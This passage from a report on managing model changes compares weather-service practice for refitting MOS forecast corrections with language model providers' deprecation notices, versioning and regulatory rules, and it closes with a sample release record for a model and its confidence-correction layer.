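Complaints also distort the record, because users are more likely to report wrong answers than right ones. If they report 5% of wrong answers and 0.5% of right ones, a model that is right 88% of the time will be right in only 42% of the reported cases. Complaints can still alert the operator to a problem. In the 2026 case, Anthropic said users' reports allowed it to find and fix the faults. The operator can use complaints to decide where to look, and the random audit to estimate the success rate.

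## Managing model changes: notices, approvals and records

An operator who learns the date of a model change in advance can test and refit the correction layer before users see the new model's answers. Weather services publish the dates of changes to both the model and the correction weeks ahead. Language model providers announce when they will retire a model, but they give less warning when they change a model without renaming it.

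### One American change, from notice to operation

In the winter of 2014–15, the American weather service planned an upgrade of its global weather model, the Global Forecast System (GFS). MDL wanted to avoid a repeat of 2001, when a new model had run with the old correction, so it prepared new MOS equations to start on the same day as the upgrade.

The National Weather Service announced the details in *Changes to GFS-based Model Output Statistics (MOS) Guidance* (2014), which it amended on 5 December. The amendment moved the start by a week, to the 12:00 UTC model run on 14 January 2015, and left users 40 days to prepare. The notice also lists the identifiers of the affected messages and warns that lines would appear or disappear as stations changed, which matters to users whose software reads the bulletins automatically.

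MDL had fitted new winter equations for temperature, dew point, wind, precipitation type and snowfall. It kept the existing regional equations for rain probability, cloud cover and thunderstorms, and only added stations to them. In 2006, a model change had also degraded the temperature equations more than the pooled rain equations.

Until the switch, a web page showed the old and new bulletins together. A forecaster could look up a familiar station and see how much its forecast would change.

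The service also warned users where the new guidance might be worse. MDL had fewer past winter forecasts from the new model for the 06:00 and 18:00 UTC runs, so the equations for those runs were less well tuned. It had not refitted the equations for mesonets, which are dense local networks of automatic stations, and planned to reduce the influence of those stations on its temperature and wind maps until it could. It also dropped 1,468 volunteer-network stations that had closed, stopped reporting or supplied too few cases for a stable equation.

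The repairs came ten weeks later. The National Weather Service's *Upcoming changes to GFS-based MOS text and BUFR products* gives 24 March 2015 as the planned date for the mesonet equations and the warm-season equations. MDL also refitted the winter temperature and dew point equations with three more months of data. MDL had therefore started with the equations users needed that winter and left the warm-season ones until spring.

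Start dates often change. The National Weather Service postponed one set of GFS equations from 26 January to 3 March 2010, according to its *Official NWS Notifications*, a list of notices from 2003 to 2012. It moved another set from 3 to 15 November 2016, according to its *Changes to GFS-based Model Output Statistics (MOS) Guidance* (2016). Users could download forecasts from the new equations about a month before the 2016 switch. A few stations kept their old equations because they had too little data for new ones.

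The National Weather Service's *Changes to the GFS-based Model Output Statistics (MOS) Guidance* (2023) scheduled the switch for 6 June 2023, with a postponement to the next quiet weekday if that day was a Critical Weather Day or had other significant weather. A language model's operator could similarly avoid switching a tax assistant's model in the week of a filing deadline.

The 2023 notice also lists the model versions that produced the fitting data. All were built on FV3, the program that computes the motion of the air, and a significant part of the data came from the latest, version 16. The 2023 update to the equations was meant to bring them closer to a model already in operation. The correction was therefore updated after the model, whereas in 2015 the two were to change together.

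### Hearings, public comment and change logs

In the years around the 2001 upgrade, CAFTI, a National Weather Service committee, heard the results of parallel tests before a model change went into operation. MDL could present evidence to the committee about the change's effect on MOS.

The service also asked for public comment before it ended a product. In July 2008 it invited comments on proposals to replace the guidance based on the old Eta model and to end all products of another old regional model, the NGM. It later issued final notices for both, and in 2009 it sent a reminder about the NGM.

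The National Weather Service's log of MOS changes from 1999 to 2004 gives the date, the first affected model run and a short description for each change. Old and new products could overlap for a long time. New short-range bulletins based on the global model began on 30 May 2000, and the old ones ended 23 months later, on 30 April 2002. The old extended-range bulletins continued until April 2003, almost three years after their replacements began.

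The log also records events outside the correction, including the May 2001 change in model physics, which MDL expected to affect MOS, and days when a test of the backup computers would delay or cancel the guidance. Anyone who later finds odd forecasts in the archive can check the log for changes to the equations, the model or the computers.

None of these practices gave MDL a veto over model changes. In 2001 the service introduced the new model despite its cool bias. In 2006 it replaced the Eta model, notified users of the effect on the Eta-based guidance, and kept the old model running to provide input for the equations.

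A global model also serves hurricane forecasters, airlines and other users who may never read a MOS bulletin. Giving the correction's owners a veto over model changes would let one product hold back improvements for all of them, as the 1991 freeze did for the regional system. Without a veto, the owners need early notice of changes and enough time to refit the correction.

### Canada replaces its updateable system

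The Meteorological Service of Canada's updateable MOS (UMOS) adapted to new weather models for 25 years before the service replaced it with PROGNOS. The service's *Chronology of changes to the Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS)* records the introduction of PROGNOS version 1.0.0 with the 12:00 UTC run on 23 July 2025 and links to the official announcement and technical specifications.

PROGNOS had been in development for at least eight years. A poster by Teakles (2017) describes built-in tools for checking each statistical model and tracking how its error falls as training data accumulate.

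The Meteorological Service of Canada told users that PROGNOS handles three times as many Canadian stations as UMOS, issues hourly forecasts instead of three-hourly ones, and adapts more easily to frequent changes in the weather models. It described PROGNOS's forecasts as better than or comparable to UMOS's, so much of the case for replacing UMOS was about coverage and upkeep rather than accuracy.

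Both sets of forecasts remained available until 22 October 2025, the removal date that the Meteorological Service of Canada confirmed in a later reminder. Users had 91 days to compare the two and change their software. Each file name includes the system and the statistical method, according to the Service's *Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS) data statistically post-processed in GeoJSON format*, so users can tell which correction produced an archived forecast. According to the same documentation, a corrected forecast may be missing because a station's observations are too few or too poor to support an equation. Even a small correction to the file names in April 2026 came with an advance notice and a reminder from the Service.

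The Canadian log also shows that users now need a forecast's date as well as its version number to identify exactly what produced it. Between the introduction of version 9.0.0 of the global system in June 2024 and the arrival of PROGNOS, the service made six changes to how the system takes in observations without changing the version number. In 2014, a similar change had raised the number from 3.1.0 to 3.1.1.

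### Keeping the correction maintainable

Vannitsem and colleagues, most of whom work at European weather services, recommend separate systems for developing and running a correction, so that experiments cannot interrupt the forecasts that customers receive. A new method should first go through a trial on past data that covers several seasons and enough rare events. After launch, the service should check that live performance matches the trial, and run a new trial whenever the weather model changes.

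They also recommend recording the quality of the forecasts that customers actually received. Rerunning today's code on last year's inputs cannot replace that record, because the code, the inputs or the delivery may have differed at the time. For a correction layer, this means storing the raw confidence, the displayed probability and the versions of the model and the correction layer with every answer.

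Staff turnover is another risk. A correction can outlast the people who built it, as some Canadian equations from 1987 did, so knowledge of it has to pass easily from one person to the next. Vannitsem and colleagues suggest readable code, version control and up-to-date documentation, and they advise against maintaining too many different systems, since each needs its own upkeep. An operator with a separate layer for every product and language would likewise have many systems to maintain at each model change.

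### What language model providers commit to

The main commitments from two large providers, as of early December 2026, are:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before retirement | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, and possibly 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| Example of a moving name | chat-latest | claude-sonnet-4-5, a short name for a dated version |
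| Sampling temperature | Not adjustable in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and adjustable in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only with reasoning off | Removed from the API version of 21 October 2026 |

The notice periods come from OpenAI's deprecations page and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI allows itself a faster schedule for safety or compliance reasons, and in practice the period can also be shorter than the general rule. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That three months' notice is half its stated minimum for generally available models. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, from 23 November to 22 January. Partner-operated cloud platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own dates for Anthropic's models.

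Customers can misread a notice. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether the retirement of a dated version of GPT-5 mini also covered the undated name. OpenAI's list includes both. Software can check dates more reliably than people who read emails. OpenAI's interface has an optional field for a model's shutdown date, and KNMI, the Dutch weather service, includes the end date of an old data interface in every response from it, at least two months ahead.

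#### Names that stay fixed and names that move

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights and configuration behind each model ID unchanged. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, these IDs have not included a date, but each still refers to one fixed version. For older models, a short name without a date points to the latest dated version, so whether an undated name is fixed depends on the model's generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists a default version without a date in its name.

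OpenAI intends chat-latest to change over time. According to its *Changelog*, the model changed on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, at intervals of 43, 62 and 48 days. At 50 graded answers a day, the earlier monitoring test took about 53 days to detect a 5-point error in the 80% band. Two of the three intervals are shorter than that, so the model would often change before the operator had enough grades to judge the correction layer. OpenAI recommends its other models for production.

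A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change, occasionally with minor visible effects. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later, without changing their names, fixed a fault that had degraded their understanding of images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A layer fitted on image questions during those three days would have reflected the success rates of a faulty system. The record therefore has to include the date, as with Canada's version 9.0.0.

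#### Signals that a new release removes

A layer can also lose its input at an upgrade. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, so a customer whose layer reads GPT-4o's token probabilities could get them from the new model only by running it without reasoning. Developers had met similar restrictions earlier and discuss an error message rejecting such requests for reasoning models in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*

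Without a temperature setting, the customer can still sample repeatedly but can no longer choose how varied the samples are. A correction layer that learned from agreement between samples at one temperature may then receive agreement scores on a different scale.

Training confidence into the policy is also becoming harder for OpenAI's customers. From 6 January 2027, even active users of its self-serve fine-tuning will be unable to start new training jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will shut down when their base models do. OpenAI has also scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, which is a good reason to keep graded answers and test code outside the provider's systems.

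OpenAI's GPT-6 guide describes changes in behaviour, such as a greater tendency to ask the user for clarification, but gives no calibration figures. On its deprecations page, OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, latency and cost. A customer with a correction layer also has to compare confidence. Providers would help by publishing the calibration of the base and final models on a standard question set, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023, but customers would still need to test on their own questions.

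### Owning the model, or only the layer

A laboratory that owns both the model and the correction layer can do what the American service planned for January 2015. It can refit the layer on the release candidate, release the two together and list the areas where the layer is less reliable. It can also read hidden states, keep the old model running during the transition and delay the release if the test reveals a fault.

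Even when one organization owns both the model and the correction layer, the teams responsible may not coordinate. NCEP and MDL belonged to the same weather service, but MDL still spent two and a half years without equations for the model that replaced the Eta. A laboratory can avoid this by requiring a tested correction layer before it releases a model.

A customer who owns only the layer has to work within the provider's dates. The 2,000 answers in the earlier question bank required 100 hours of human grading. A reviewer working 20 hours a week would need five weeks, which leaves 25 days of Anthropic's 60-day notice period for refitting, testing and a gradual switch. With two weeks' notice for a preview model, the same reviewer could grade only 800 answers before the shutdown.

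A customer can start grading a likely successor as soon as it is released, and treat the retirement notice as a deadline. For example, when Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5, its recommended replacement, Claude Opus 5.5, was already available. The customer can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider can withdraw it.

Within the customer's own organisation, the layer's owner can be given the power to withhold the displayed probability, but not to block the new model. The model can then go into service on time and show no probability until the layer has passed its test. A language model's answer is often still useful without a probability. Such a rule would have been less useful to MDL, because forecasters relied on the corrected temperatures themselves.

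### Medical devices and high-risk systems

Some operators also need a regulator's approval, or must repeat a formal assessment, before they change a model or its confidence-correction layer. Two sets of rules show how such changes might be classified.

#### The American rule for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes an authorised medical device may need a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows the manufacturer to include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original submission. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without new submissions.

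In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a device that suggests diagnoses and gives each one a probability, the plan could allow the manufacturer to refit the confidence-correction layer on at least 500 new cases from three hospitals, provided that the Brier score does not get worse and the probabilities are not off by more than 5 points for any patient group.

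Replacing the language model is harder to fit into the plan, which has to describe specific changes that the manufacturer can test by a stated protocol. The manufacturer cannot describe a model that its vendor has not yet released. The plan might cover an upgrade to a known successor, but an unspecified future model would probably fall outside it. Switching to that model would then need a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

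#### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a *conformity assessment* before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A *substantial modification* triggers a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

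A refit that the initial assessment covers is therefore not a substantial modification, nor is an unplanned refit that leaves compliance and purpose unaffected. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) separately excludes changes that the provider determined and documented in advance. A layer that adjusts itself after each graded answer could qualify for this exclusion if its documentation limits how far the constant may move.

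A new language model is more likely to affect the whole system's accuracy, and would often need a new assessment unless the provider had planned for the change. Under Article 25, a customer who makes a substantial modification to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so providers need to check which date applies to their system.

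| Change | FDA, with an authorised plan | EU AI Act, high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the layer by the planned procedure | No new submission if the result meets the plan's limits | Not substantial |
| Make the layer read a different signal | Outside the plan unless the plan describes it | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose |
| Replace the language model | Probably a new submission | Probably substantial if unplanned |

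The FDA's rule applies only to medical devices, and the EU's only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Most products with a correction layer fall under neither, so their operators have to set their own conditions for a change.

### A release record for the model and its layer

An operator can put the essential facts about a model and its layer on one page and issue a new page whenever either changes. The record below is for an invented assistant that answers questions on history, science and law. The layer takes the subject as an input because a single curve for all three subjects had produced confidence scores that were far too high for law.

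| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Fixed model ID, API version, medium reasoning effort, prompt version 14, in service since 3 March |
| Layer | Version 7, a logistic equation that reads the stated percentage and the subject |
| Fitting data | 4,000 bank questions that this model answered on 10–12 February, 2,400 marked by key and 1,600 by people |
| Test data | 1,000 new questions that nobody used for fitting |
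| Overall scores | Brier score 0.17 raw and 0.13 corrected, AUROC 0.78 after correction |
| Average confidence minus share right | History +1 point (±3), science −2 (±3), law +4 (±7) |
| Valid range | English questions on these three subjects, with a stated confidence of 50% to 99% |
| Known weakness | Few law questions about countries outside Europe |
| Fallback | Show the answer without a percentage |
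| Owner | A named person and a deputy, either of whom can switch the layer off |
| Approval | The product manager, after reading the scores for each subject |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, API version, settings or prompt; a monitoring alarm; 30 days before the model's retirement; or 12 months after release |

Several of these entries have counterparts in the weather notices. The American service named the model versions in its fitting data, warned users about the weaker runs and gave telephone numbers for the people responsible. The expiry condition goes further. The Canadian wind equations stayed in use from 1989 to 2000, through several model changes, with no date on which someone had to renew or withdraw them.

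Before each request, software can compare the model ID, API version and prompt version with those in the record, and withhold the percentage if any of them differs. This check would not detect a fix like OpenAI's of September 2026, because the names did not change. The layer's owner therefore also has to read the provider's changelog and mark the record as expired when an entry affects the model.
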